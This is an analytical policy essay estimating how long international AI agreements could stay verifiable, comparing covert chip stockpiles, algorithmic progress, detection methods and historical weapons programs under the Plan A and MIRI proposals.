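The number of conversations a model can hold at once depends on how many chips run it. DeepSeek reported that over one day in February 2025 it used about 1,800 H800s on average to produce 168 billion tokens. Each chip therefore produced about 1,000 tokens a second, enough for about 50 conversations at the speed its users got. If the compute needed to run a model grows in proportion to its size, each chip could run about 12 conversations with Kimi K3, which is four times the size of DeepSeek's model. A covert project with 100,000 H100e could then run about 1.2 million conversations at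 once, if it used no chips for anything else.

That would be an enormous research staff, so compute limits offer little protection against a state with that many hidden chips. They still leave the project far behind its legal competitors, which had over 200 times as many chips at the end of 2025. A criminal group with 40 chips could run only a few hundred conversations at once.

Limits on compute do little to prevent harm that a single copy of a model can do. AISI estimated that one long attempt at breaking into its simulated company network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. In an experiment described in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Running a model of a given capability also takes less hardware over time. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough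 to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

### The case for open weights

AISI warns about the risks of open models but also lists their benefits. Users can run an open model on their own machines without sending data to anyone, adapt it to their needs, and rely on it because the developer cannot change or withdraw it. Safety researchers can study its internal workings, as some AISI staff do. Lohn says even major American companies use Chinese open models, because doing so lets them keep sensitive data on their own servers.

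Open models also serve people whom large companies neglect. Mozilla describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for the Māori language, and East African farmers who diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs on a phone without a signal. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model and published everything, including the data.

A ban on dangerous models could leave most small ones alone, but not all of these projects are small. The largest version of the Swiss model, Apertus, has 70 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out to roughly 6 × 10^24 training operations. That is six times the MIRI draft's limit on training operations, although no one considers Apertus dangerous.

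People disagree about whether open models help defenders more than attackers. Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, says the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. His company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the nonprofit SaferAI calls Delangue's claim overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Few hospitals have technical staff like Hugging Face's, so the company's success is weak evidence that hospitals could defend themselves the same way.

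Open weights also keep a few companies or governments from controlling the most capable AI. Publishing weights reduces the danger that a cheater gains a lead, because rivals get the same model. But if a capability is dangerous no matter who has it, publishing the weights makes the agreement pointless for that capability.

### Plan A's ban and open algorithms

Plan A would stop large companies from training new open-weight models after 2030, but it would not involve searching for copies of old ones. To keep power spread out, it would require companies to publish the research behind their models, so that any company with as much compute could build an equivalent. In the scenario's forecast, about ten companies in three to six countries each have at least a quarter of the leader's compute by 2035.

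This tradeoff makes sense for verification. A covert project that uses a published method needs less compute but still has to do the training, while one that starts from published weights can skip most of that work.

Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten calls the ban a real loss of freedom and doubts that publishing algorithms would fully make up for it, because a government could adopt the ban and drop the publishing rule. He also suggests that the ban might take away little. The latest open models cost more than $100 million to train, and companies may not give away models that cost $10 billion. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that Chinese companies seemed to be keeping their best models private. Releases since then, including GLM-5.3, Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon Ergo, are evidence to the contrary.

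The ban's date is a bigger problem, because if open models still trail the best models by about four months in 2030, the ban would leave everyone with weights nearly as good as the best on sale in 2029. An earlier ban would need China's agreement, since most leading open models are Chinese. According to Mozilla, the US government debated a ban in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. The White House's voluntary reviews of new models reportedly do not cover open ones. The government blocked Anthropic's Claude Fable over fears of hacking and terrorism until the company added safeguards, but nobody could do that with a model that people had already downloaded.

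### MIRI's rules and secure storage

The MIRI draft lets people keep using existing models, including open ones. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s could exceed the draft's limit on further training in about ten weeks, if the model was small enough to train in the cluster's memory. For open models, the limit therefore depends heavily on the ban on research and on people's willingness to comply.

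The draft also assumes that no existing model is catastrophically dangerous to run. Scher and colleagues say that if one were, governments would have to control the use of models as well as their training, which would be more invasive. This is their main reason for wanting to stop early. Open models that can build cyberattacks are still far from the superintelligence they fear, but each new release makes the assumption less certain.

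Governments could require better security for models that stay closed. Lohn says state laws in California and New York contain only generic requirements, and he wants specific federal standards for companies with large computing budgets or at least $500 million in revenue. Strong protection would be expensive and slow to build. RAND researchers concluded in 2024 that no AI company could yet protect its weights from the most capable state hackers.

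Limiting how much data can leave the servers helps prevent theft, since a model's answers are small files and its weights are a huge one. But a busy company's answers can add up to as much data as the weights. DeepSeek produced 168 billion tokens in a day, which at about four bytes per token is about 0.7 terabytes, almost exactly the size of its model at eight bits per weight. A limit just high enough for its customers would therefore also be high enough to let a full copy of the weights out every day. Thieves who could hide their traffic in only 1% of that flow would need more than three months, which gives a company time to notice them.

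Better security would not stop a government from copying the weights of companies in its own territory. The government could order a company to hand them over, or send an employee with a hard drive, and foreign inspectors would not detect this by checking the chips at the data center. Under Plan A, each government would always have a domestic model near the ceiling to copy. Under the MIRI draft, each could copy its companies' best models from when the agreement began, including unreleased ones.

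## Finding a hidden project once it is running

Copied weights do nothing until someone runs or trains them on chips. A covert project therefore has to hide its chips, power supply and staff for as long as it lasts, and each extra year gives the other side another chance to find them. This is the main factor counteracting the decline in verifiability.

### How the chance of exposure adds up

Let p be the chance that the other side finds the project in any one year. If the years are independent, meaning that surviving one year does not change the odds in the next, the project's chance of staying hidden for t years is:

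**(1 − p)^t**

At 20% a year, a project has a 33% chance of lasting five years and an 11% chance of lasting ten.

| Chance of exposure each year | Still hidden after 5 years | Still hidden after 10 years | Exposure becomes more likely than not after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 13.5 years |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 6.6 years |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 3.1 years |
| 40% | 8% | 0.6% | 1.4 years |

The longer a hidden project lasts, the more likely inspectors are to find it, but fast algorithmic progress lets the project finish sooner. If inspectors have a 20% chance of finding it each year, the project in the earlier example has about a one-in-three chance of finishing undetected. If the compute it needs falls tenfold a year instead of threefold, its wait shrinks from 4.2 years to two and its chance of finishing undetected rises to about half.

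The chance of exposure is probably not independent from year to year, because some projects are much better hidden than others and inspectors don't know which kind they face. Suppose that half of possible projects are careless, with a 35% chance of exposure each year, and half are careful, with a 5% chance. The average in the first year is still 20%. But inspectors catch most of the careless projects early, so a project that has survived five years is 87% likely to be a careful one, and its chance of exposure in the sixth year is only about 9%. Of all these projects, 31% would stay hidden for ten years, almost three times as many as the simple formula predicts. Many years without an exposure are therefore weaker evidence of compliance than they would be if the years were independent.

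The yearly chance of detection also depends on what the project is doing. Building a site takes trucks, contractors and large purchases, while a finished site with its chips switched off produces few detectable signs. However, detection becomes more likely as more people learn the secret, since staff who leave still know it. Analysts can also go back through years of stored satellite images once they have a tip about where to look.

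### What searchers could find at three sizes

An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. Newer chips need roughly half as much electricity for the same computing power. Published work contains judgments about which project sizes are detectable but no measured detection rates, so the entries in this table are rough inferences from the power, money and people each size requires.

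| | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s | 1 million H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power needed | 14 megawatts, like 12,000 American homes | 140 megawatts | 1.4 gigawatts, like a large nuclear reactor |
| Satellite images | Could pass for a factory or warehouse | Cooling equipment and substations stand out, unless the site is underground | Construction is very hard to hide |
| Infrared images | Similar to many factories | Heat stands out, unless it goes into water | Heat probably stands out even in a large river |
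| Electricity records | Lost in ordinary industrial demand | Noticeable at the local substation | Needs a major grid connection or its own power plant |
| Supplier records | Around $300 million of chips, easy to split between front companies | Around $3 billion | Around $30 billion |
| Staff who could talk | Dozens of technicians, plus builders and researchers | Hundreds | Thousands |
| Challenge inspection | Owner might empty the site in days | Too big to empty quickly | Impossible to empty quickly |

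Satellites are good at finding large data centers whose owners are not hiding them. The research group Epoch AI tracks the biggest American sites from the first land clearing, and assumes that a data center starts operating about 150 days after its roof is finished unless cooling or power equipment is late. Inspectors who saw a finished roof would therefore have about five months' warning. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* explains that Epoch AI also uses building permits and local legal documents, which a government running a secret project would not publish. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as one of several methods for checking AI agreements.

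Chips inevitably produce heat, which infrared images can show. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes infrared imaging as a promising way to find camouflaged sites, but notes that a cheat could build underground and release the heat into a large body of water. In a river carrying 100 cubic meters of water a second, 10,000 H100s would raise the temperature by 0.03°C, 100,000 by 0.3°C and a million by more than 3°C. Natural variation in the river's temperature would probably hide the two smaller sites. In Plan A's scenario, China puts its covert project under a hydroelectric dam, which would provide both cooling water and electricity that never reaches the public grid.

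National electricity statistics would not help much. China uses more than 1,000 gigawatts on average, so even a million H100s would add only about a tenth of a percent. Searchers would need data from individual substations, and they would probably have to steal it.

Customs records and bank reports can reveal big purchases, but a government can build its own chips, use old ones or buy through shell companies. Unusual purchases may be the hardest to disguise, so hiding a project from one kind of search can expose it to another. Baker and colleagues give the example of an underwater data center, which satellites would miss but which only a few companies know how to build.

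Baker and colleagues rate satellite images, supplier information and inspections of suspect sites as only supplementary, because a determined state could get around each of them even if inspectors used them well. To find hidden sites, they rely more on tracking chips from the factory and on people. They give a single assessment for all projects that use thousands of chips or more for several months. Based on the table, that assessment seems right for 10,000 chips and probably too pessimistic for a million.

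### Staff, informants and intelligence agencies

Large AI projects involve many people. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's first Gemini model, not including the people who built and maintained the data centers. If each person who knows about a project has a chance q of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one of N people does so is 1 − (1 − q)^N. If q is one in 2,000, a project with 287 people has a 13% chance of exposure each year, and one with 1,254 has a 47% chance.

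Nobody knows the value of q, and a state would try to lower it by choosing loyal staff, watching them closely and telling each as little as possible. AI is also reducing N. If AI systems did most of the research and only 50 people knew what the project was for, the yearly chance would be 2.5%. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring developers to train AI engineers to refuse illegal work and report it, but a government could remove that training from its own copy of the AI.

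Inspectors could make it easier for employees to report a hidden project. Baker and colleagues propose that companies regularly send relevant employees to a building that the inspectors control, with visits of equal length so that nobody can tell who reported something. There, an employee could read the company's declarations and tell the inspectors whether they matched the work. Rewards might also help. Wasil and colleagues cite the American program that pays informants 10 to 30% of the penalties in securities cases, under which three people shared $83 million for exposing Merrill Lynch's misuse of customer funds. An informant against a secret state project would probably also need asylum.

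A covert project would not send its own staff to these meetings, but it would have to recruit them from somewhere. Inspectors could keep lists of leading researchers from publications and social media and ask about those who disappeared. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission and concluded that they were working on a bomb.

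Intelligence agencies can investigate without the suspect's permission, and the IAEA has often learned of violations from them rather than from its own inspectors. A CIA journal article, *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), argues that AI will make technical spying cheap but fill the information it collects with noise and fakes, so human sources will matter more. The article also warns that counterintelligence services may use AI to predict where a spy will meet a source. The yearly chance of exposing a hidden project could therefore fall even if agencies spent more.

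A challenge inspection, in which inspectors demand access to a suspect site at short notice, can confirm a tip, but they need the tip to know where to look. The treaty banning chemical weapons has allowed challenge inspections since 1997, but no state requested one in the treaty's first 25 years. Inspectors would have to arrive quickly, because 10,000 H100s fit in 1,250 servers weighing roughly 160 tonnes, which a few dozen trucks could remove. The power and cooling equipment left behind would be hard to explain. If the state refused entry, as North Korea did in 1993, the other parties could treat the refusal itself as a violation.

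### How long past programs stayed secret

Four well-known weapons programs suggest that the chance of exposure can be well below 20% a year.

| Program | Secret work began | Became known | Years hidden | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, uranium enrichment | About 1982 | 1991 | 9 | Defeat in the Gulf War, then inspections and a defector |
| Iran, uranium enrichment | 1985 | 2002 | 17 | An exile group's announcement about the Natanz site |
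| Libya, uranium enrichment | About 1997 | 2003 | 6 | Intelligence on its suppliers and the seizure of a shipment |
| Soviet Union, biological weapons | About 1974 | 1989 | 15 | A defector |

The programs stayed hidden for a combined 47 years and there were four exposures, a rate of about 8.5% a year. At that rate, a project would have a 64% chance of staying hidden for five years and a 41% chance of staying hidden for ten. Iraq's exposure depended on its losing a war that it had started for other reasons. If it isn't counted as a detection, the rate falls to about 6% a year and the five-year chance rises to 72%.

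The true rate may be higher than these figures, because foreign agencies sometimes suspected a program years before the public heard of it. It may also be lower, because programs that nobody has discovered cannot appear in the table. Iraq, Iran and Libya were all under IAEA safeguards, but inspectors then had much weaker powers to look for undeclared sites than an AI agreement might give them. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) notes that safeguards largely missed Iraq's program.

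Iran's case suggests that larger sites are harder to hide. Its enrichment work stayed secret for most of its 17 years while it consisted of small laboratories and purchases abroad. The large plant at Natanz became public within about two years of the start of construction. A covert AI project would instead move toward smaller sites.

Human sources played the main part in at least two of the four cases. The Soviet program employed tens of thousands of people and still lasted about 15 years before a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain. This implies that each person's chance of exposing the program was far below one in 2,000 a year.

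### Tools for checking declared data centers

A government could also hide forbidden work inside a declared data center, where it would have power, staff and an innocent explanation for both. Most methods for ruling this out are still prototypes.

Inspectors could calculate whether a company's declared work accounts for all its chips' time. For example, 10,000 H100s running for 1,000 hours provide ten million chip-hours. If the company declares a training run of 1.6 × 10^25 operations and inspectors assume that its chips reached 50% of their rated speed, the run accounts for only nine million. The other million could have gone to a secret project. But if the chips reached only 45%, the run accounts for all of them. A five-point difference in efficiency is enough to hide 10% of the cluster's time, and real efficiency varies by much more.

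Better measurements would narrow the gap. Inspectors could install *network taps*, which sample the data passing between machines, between servers in existing data centers. Recording everything that passes between individual chips would require manufacturers to redesign proprietary hardware that sits next to the chips or in the same package. Inspectors might need one device per chip, or millions in total.

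Checking declared work by re-running parts of it is difficult, because a company might invent plausible results for training it never did. Results from honestly declared work can also fail to match, since chips may add numbers in a different order and round them differently. Baker and colleagues expect that developers could solve the rounding problem for running finished models, but list tests to detect invented results as an open research problem.

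*Secure on-chip checks* would give the most precise information. A chip would start only with approved software and sign a record of the code and data it used. But the chip may be hard to trust. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security chip, and in an agreement with China the manufacturer might be helping the cheating party. According to Baker and colleagues, replacing four million H100s with more secure chips would cost about $120 billion, at $30,000 each.

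Only one version of these tools would directly affect hidden sites. If every chip needed regular digital permission to keep working, a diverted chip would soon become useless. That version would require extremely good protection against tampering and would give whoever issued the permissions great power over other countries' computers. It would not affect chips already sold without the feature.

### Readiness and the closing window

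Estimates of when these tools could be ready range from one year to about five. Astral Codex Ten reports that Plan A expects monitoring technology for data centers within one to two years. Harack and colleagues estimate about five years, though they say "a few years" of intense work might be enough. Their estimate is deliberately cautious because it assumes that training can spread across small data centers, that algorithms improve quickly, and that inspectors must check even secret military uses without learning the secrets. Plan A's figure assumes two frightened governments with plenty of money, but it still seems optimistic for technology that an intelligence agency would try to defeat, since Baker and colleagues want expert attackers to test any design before mass production.

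Two companies describe their 2026 pilots in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026). Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a system that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, has put monitoring equipment on H100 servers in a research cluster, where a government-funded team tries to defeat it. Lucid's pilot is more informative because that team controls the test plan and publishes its results, including failures. Both companies would benefit from more spending on verification. The pilots cover only a few racks, while an agreement would cover millions of chips.

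The verification window would be closing during the delay. If governments began five years of work on the day they signed, the tools would be ready only after the 4.2-year window in the earlier example had closed. With tenfold progress a year and a two-year window, even Plan A's estimate leaves little or no time.

Until the tools work, a country could also use some of its declared chips in secret. Suppose it has ten million declared H100e and inspectors can account for only 95% of their use. The other 5% is equivalent to 500,000 H100e, five times the 100,000 hidden chips in the example. Using both would cut the window from 4.2 years to about 2.6. This is close to a worst case, because the country would have to spread the secret work across many sites and fool the staff at each. It still suggests that governments should fund the tools before they decide whether they want a treaty.

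### A model of concealment against detection

Allison and Herzog study a similar race in nuclear proliferation. They give a state's ability to hide a weapons program a score P, the rest of the world's ability to detect it a score D, and subtract:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

They call the result the Relative Advantage Index. It starts at −30, with P at 20 and D at 50, because they judge that detection currently has a clear advantage. If the index rises above zero, the advantage shifts to hiding, and states that had kept their options open may start secret programs.

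Allison and Herzog expect P to follow an S-curve, growing rapidly as companies improve AI and manufacturing tools for commercial reasons, then leveling off. D improves in steps, usually after a crisis. The discovery of Iraq's program, for example, led to stronger inspection powers.

A simple calculation shows why steps may not be enough. If P grows 20% a year and D stays at 50, P overtakes D after about five years. If a crisis just before then raises D by ten points, that delays the crossover by only a year. The starting scores are judgments and the growth rate here is invented, so the dates mean little. Allison and Herzog present the index as an aid to thinking, not a forecast.

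The comparison with AI agreements is reasonably close, because algorithms improve continually while governments fund inspection in bursts. But nuclear inspectors have an advantage over chip inspectors, because making bomb material still takes a physical plant that AI advice cannot make much smaller. Better AI could also improve detection, for instance by sorting satellite images, though nobody knows by how much.

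### When officials explain the evidence away

All these methods depend on people to decide what the evidence means. Plan A lists ways its deal could fail, including regulators who defer to companies and leaders who underestimate risks because they want to succeed. In these cases the monitoring works, but the people in charge find reasons to ignore it. Plan A relies on incentives to deter deliberate cheating, but incentives do less to stop an official from choosing the most convenient interpretation of an ambiguous report.

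Disputes over evidence of arms control violations have lasted for years. In 1979 anthrax from a military laboratory killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent American scientists found this plausible until Russia's president admitted the military's role in 1992. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the treaty limiting missile defenses. The Soviet Union said the radar was for tracking spacecraft and did not admit the violation until 1989, a six-year delay that is longer than the whole window in the AI example.

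Officials can also make the opposite mistake and treat weak evidence as strong, as the United States and Britain did before invading Iraq in 2003 over weapons programs that no longer existed. A false accusation could cause an AI agreement to collapse, so some caution about alarms is justified.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a rival is running a covert project. A warning sign appears in 50% of years when such a project exists and in 10% of years when it does not. If the sign appears, the chance that the project exists is only 36%. A second, independent sign of the same quality raises it to 74%. Officials who dismiss each sign separately as probably innocent can therefore miss strong combined evidence of a project.

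Dismissing real evidence has the same effect as failing to find it. If searchers find evidence of a hidden project in 20% of years but officials act on it only half the time, the effective detection rate is 10% a year, and the project's chance of lasting five years rises from 33% to 59%.

Baker and colleagues suggest several responses to a warning that fall between ignoring it and ending the agreement. Inspectors could first ask for an explanation, then interview more staff and sample more chips at the suspect site, and then demand more intrusive access. In an extreme case, they could ask the suspect to switch off some data centers while they investigate. Smaller penalties could deter a state from committing many ambiguous violations that add up to a large one.

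Negotiators could also specify in advance which findings trigger which step, and how many days each side has to respond. Officials would then have to justify inaction, and an inspection would seem less like an accusation. But a government that feared losing the agreement could still stall, and would be under the most pressure to do so when the evidence pointed to a nearly finished project.

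## How long an agreement could stay verifiable

The faster a hidden project could finish, the less stalling an agreement can tolerate. The earlier examples of the verification window used round numbers, but published estimates exist for most of the inputs. The window depends on the gap between the compute the forbidden capability needs and the compute hidden chips can supply in a year, and on how fast that gap closes. The cases below assume that the United States and China sign at the end of 2026.

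### Three cases

The compute needed is the hardest input to estimate, because it depends on which capability the agreement forbids. Scher and colleagues want to stop before AI can automate AI research, and they cite independent experts whose median dates for this ran from 2028 to 2033. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, recorded in July 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median. The cases use the ends of 2026, 2028 and 2030.

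Those dates can be converted into amounts of compute. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* refers to a trend in which the largest training runs grow fourfold a year and reach 3 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2030. On that trend, the largest run would take about 1.2 × 10^27 operations at the end of 2026 and 1.9 × 10^28 at the end of 2028. Methods would also improve. If they improved threefold a year, a run at the end of 2028 would achieve what takes nine times as many operations with 2026 methods. The compute needed on the first day is therefore about 1.7 × 10^29 operations for the 2028 date and, with a factor of 81, about 2.4 × 10^31 for the 2030 date.

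The cases take their hidden stock from the low, median and high figures in Epoch AI's estimate of chips smuggled into China through 2025. Many of those chips would probably be declared, but the estimate also leaves out chips that a government could buy legally or make domestically. The median of 660,000 H100e is about a quarter of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China can use, which is a lot for a government to hide. Plan A's estimate of what a state could divert, applied to a world stock of about 55 million, gives a median closer to 410,000. Using that figure would lengthen the central window by only five months.

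The last input is how fast the required compute falls after signing. The central case uses the older threefold trend rather than Epoch AI's best guess of tenfold, because the tenfold estimate describes years without restrictions and an agreement should slow research at least somewhat. The favorable case uses twofold, the bottom of Epoch AI's range, and the unfavorable case uses tenfold. As before, the chips run at 30% of their rated speed for a year, so each H100e performs about 9.4 × 10^21 operations.

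| | Favorable to inspectors | Central | Unfavorable |
|---|---|---|---|
| When companies would otherwise automate AI research | End of 2030 | End of 2028 | End of 2026 |
| Operations needed on the first day | 2.4 × 10^31 | 1.7 × 10^29 | 1.2 × 10^27 |
| Hidden chips | 290,000 H100e | 660,000 H100e | 1.6 million H100e |
| Operations they can perform in a year | 2.7 × 10^27 | 6.2 × 10^27 | 1.5 × 10^28 |
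| Yearly fall in compute needed | 2-fold | 3-fold | 10-fold |
| Verification window | 13 years | 3.0 years | None |

In the central case, the gap is about 27-fold and shrinks threefold a year, so it closes in ln(27) / ln(3) = 3.0 years. In the favorable case, the gap is about 8,900-fold and halves every year, so it closes in ln(8,900) / ln(2) = 13 years. In the unfavorable case there is no gap, because the hidden chips could finish the forbidden run in about a month.

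The next table changes one input of the central case at a time.

| Input | Better for inspectors | Window | Worse for inspectors | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When companies would otherwise automate AI research | End of 2030 | 7.5 years | End of 2026 | None |
| Yearly fall in compute needed | 2-fold | 4.8 years | 10-fold | 1.4 years |
| Hidden chips | 290,000 H100e | 3.8 years | 1.6 million H100e | 2.2 years |

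The length of the window depends most on the forbidden capability, and nobody can measure how far away that capability is. If its true date were the end of 2027, a year before Kokotajlo's median, the central window would be nine months. Research speed would matter even more if a research ban worked well, because with progress of 20% a year the central window would last 18 years. The hidden stock matters least, though it is the only input that chip inspections directly address.

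These estimates don't account for stolen weights. If the project began with a copied model that left only 5% of the work to do, the central estimate of the window would shrink from three years to about three months.

### Adding the chance of detection

In the central case, the project could begin its training run after three years and finish after four. If the yearly chance of detection were 8.5%, the rate at which four past weapons programs came to light, the project would have a 70% chance of staying hidden for all four years. At 20% a year, it would have a 41% chance. Searchers would need a yearly chance of about 16% to be more likely than not to detect the project before it finished.

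A constant rate probably overstates the chance of exposure early on and understates it later, because a careful state would leave its chips switched off until the final year. If 660,000 H100e were all H100s, running them would take about 900 megawatts, as much as a large power plant produces, and newer chips would need about half that. If the chance of exposure is 5% a year while the chips are in storage and 40% in the year they run, the project has about an even chance of finishing. Many of the exposures would come in the last year, though, and an alarm a month before the model is ready would be of little use to officials who need several months to agree on what it means.

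Detection helps most when inspectors already have plenty of time. In the favorable case, a project would have to stay hidden for 14 years, and at the historical detection rate it would have a 29% chance of doing so. In the unfavorable case, even inspectors with a 20% chance of detecting a project each year would have only about a 2% chance of finding it during its month of training.

### Plan A's estimate of more than a decade

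The AI Futures Project reached a much longer estimate using a different approach. The formula above assumes that a hidden project gets better methods from outside without having to develop them. Plan A's supplement on covert projects assumes that a hidden project must make most of its progress itself, and slowly, because research needs chips.

The supplement takes the earlier estimate of how many chips a state could divert and uses it in a model of AI progress in which compute is a key driver. The aim is to estimate how long a project using those chips would need to set off its own intelligence explosion and gain a decisive strategic advantage. Astral Codex Ten gives the answer as "somewhere north of a decade".

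A rough calculation, much simpler than the supplement's model, shows how an estimate of that size could arise. Suppose the scenario's companies, with about 100 million H100e for research, would need one more year to reach the dangerous level, and research speed rises with the square root of compute. A hidden project with 500,000 H100e, as in one branch of the scenario, has 1/200 of the compute, so it works about 1/14 as fast and needs about 14 years. With 1.5 million H100e, the supplement's median before any allowance for detection, it needs about eight years. If research depends more heavily on compute, with speed rising as its 0.7 power, the project with 1.5 million H100e needs about 19 years.

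Kokotajlo makes the same point in the July interview, saying that about 99% of the compute that matters is in large data centers that governments could declare, and that a project running on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones.

### Why the two methods disagree

The main disagreement is about where the project gets its methods. With Plan A's median of 1.5 million hidden H100e in the central case above, the window lasts only 2.3 years if methods improve threefold a year. For the window to last a decade, the project's methods could improve by no more than about 28% a year, counting both what it learns from others and what it discovers itself.

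That condition is hard to meet, especially under a plan that requires companies to publish their research. The AI Futures Project proposes that regulators steer companies toward progress that is hard to transfer, such as huge libraries of training exercises, methods tied to particular hardware, and methods that work only at a scale no hidden project could reach. Publishing also reduces the incentive to look for new methods, since a company could not keep them to itself. But one of the scenario's writers has accepted that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation.

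A critic in the online discussion doubted that regulators could slow progress by more than a factor of two. He imagined an understaffed American agency trying to work out whether an Indian company's new training data had made its model smarter, while other companies were already copying it. If progress is threefold a year, halving its pace leaves about 1.7-fold a year, which would give a window of 4.5 years. For a system of national regulators with many other complaints to handle, 1.7-fold seems a more plausible guess than 28% a year. Progress could conceivably be slower if most of it depends on scale, as Forethought's analysis suggests.

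Kokotajlo has one good argument for low leakage. He thinks Chinese progress mostly piggybacks on American progress, so slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too. The argument holds only if American companies stop producing new methods. If they keep producing and publishing them, the projects to fear are those that are good at using American methods.

Another reader pointed out that the project would have enough computing power and would lack only the right algorithm. If a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, a common but very uncertain guess, 1.5 million H100e have the speed of about 1.5 million brains. The reader also asked what would stop the project from rediscovering methods that everyone else had agreed not to use. The writers replied mainly that algorithms spread while compute does not.

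The decade also assumes an early start. In the scenario, the deal begins about a year before AI can take over all the coding in AI research. One of the writers said that things look very good from that starting point, but that hidden projects become much more worrying if the deal begins at that milestone or later, because a project would then start with a staff of AI researchers. By the earlier estimate of about 12 conversations per chip, 1.5 million H100e could run about 18 million conversations at once. Square-root calculations based on the companies' head start would no longer apply, because the project could copy the companies' best AI researchers as a file.

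The two methods also define success differently. Under the formula, a hidden project succeeds when it reaches a fixed capability, whereas under Plan A it must gain a decisive advantage over rivals whose own AI keeps improving. A project could therefore meet the formula's definition in year three and still not meet Plan A's in year ten, so Plan A's decade is a poor guide to an agreement that freezes everyone else's AI development. One of the scenario's writers made a similar point about a proposal to dismantle the chip industry. He thought that 100,000 hidden chips would give little strategic advantage under Plan A but might give more under a long pause. By 2040, the project could have improved its algorithms ten- or a hundredfold and be a few years from automating research. He said it was not obvious how such a case would turn out.

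### How sure the AI Futures Project is

The project's members do not treat the estimate of a decade as settled, and Larsen thinks more work could significantly improve the analysis. Another writer was very confident that no hidden project would remain by 2040, because of lie detectors and tools that check data centers without exposing their secrets. Without those tools, he was less sure, but still thought it very likely that someone would find a project of that size.

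Given the historical record, "very likely" over ten years is a strong claim. To have a 90% chance of success within a decade, searchers would need about a 20% chance each year, more than twice the rate for the four weapons programs. Reliable lie detectors do not exist yet, but they could raise the rate because people like Pasechnik would no longer have to volunteer what they knew.

The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5 to 20%. Even if governments do, Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

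### How long MIRI thinks its agreement would last

Scher and colleagues don't estimate how many years an agreement would stay verifiable. They wrote in November 2025 that their proposed agreement would be technically enough to forestall superintelligence "if implemented today", and probably enough if governments acted soon. They think a five-year pause could reduce the risk substantially but might not be long enough, so the halt might have to last decades.

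In the central case, a halt could stay verifiable for 20 years only if methods improve by less than about 18% a year, or about 31% if a tenth of the hidden chips also fail each year. How long a halt stays verifiable therefore depends almost entirely on the research ban. Without the ban, Scher and colleagues expect acceptable forms of verification to last only a few years.

A sudden jump in efficiency, a new approach to AI, or a dangerous model that already exists when governments sign could each break the agreement sooner. Scher and colleagues add another threat, which is that a model can become more capable by using more compute while it answers. A cap on training does not limit this gain, and they saw early signs of it in OpenAI's reasoning models.

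Countries outside the agreement also limit how long it could last. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two countries stopped but did not make others comply, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years, even if neither government cheated. This is shorter than the central window, so recruiting or restraining other states would be urgent from the first day.

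Another weakness is that breakout time, the time a state needs to build the forbidden AI once it openly abandons the deal, could be short because the draft by Scher and colleagues leaves existing chips in use. If governments instead scrapped the chips and the chip factories, rebuilding might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues decided against this because they judged that strong verification and a will to enforce would be enough, and that people should keep the benefits of existing AI.

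Politics may end an agreement before technology makes it unverifiable. According to Astral Codex Ten, the biggest risk of going too slowly under Plan A is that the deal collapses, and the second biggest is a hidden project. The nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades before tensions over Ukraine undid the last one, and the 2015 deal with Iran barely survived two years. Partly because of this record, Plan A aims to be finished within about a decade. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes Plan A's purpose as slowing superintelligence until the world is ready, not preventing it. MIRI's halt would have to outlast many changes of government in both countries, and world leaders might decide that a rival's secret project was a bigger danger than abandoning the agreement and building superintelligence themselves.

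### What a year of delay costs

Suppose inspectors would miss the same share of chips whenever an agreement began. With the world's stock growing 2.5-fold a year, a year's delay multiplies the hidden chips by 2.5. With threefold progress, it also cuts the compute they need to a third. The starting gap therefore shrinks 7.5-fold, and the window loses

**ln(2.5 × 3) / ln(3) = 1.8 years**

for every year that governments wait. One of those years is simply the year that passes. The other ten months come from the extra chips.

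| Agreement begins | Hidden chips | Operations needed | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 660,000 H100e | 1.7 × 10^29 | 3.0 years |
| End of 2027 | 1.65 million H100e | 5.6 × 10^28 | 1.2 years |
| End of 2028 | 4.1 million H100e | 1.9 × 10^28 | None |

In the central case, the window disappears for agreements that begin after about August 2028. A race could bring that date forward. Epoch AI found in its analysis of a national AI project that the United States could reach a training run of 3 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, three years ahead of the trend, if it pooled its resources.

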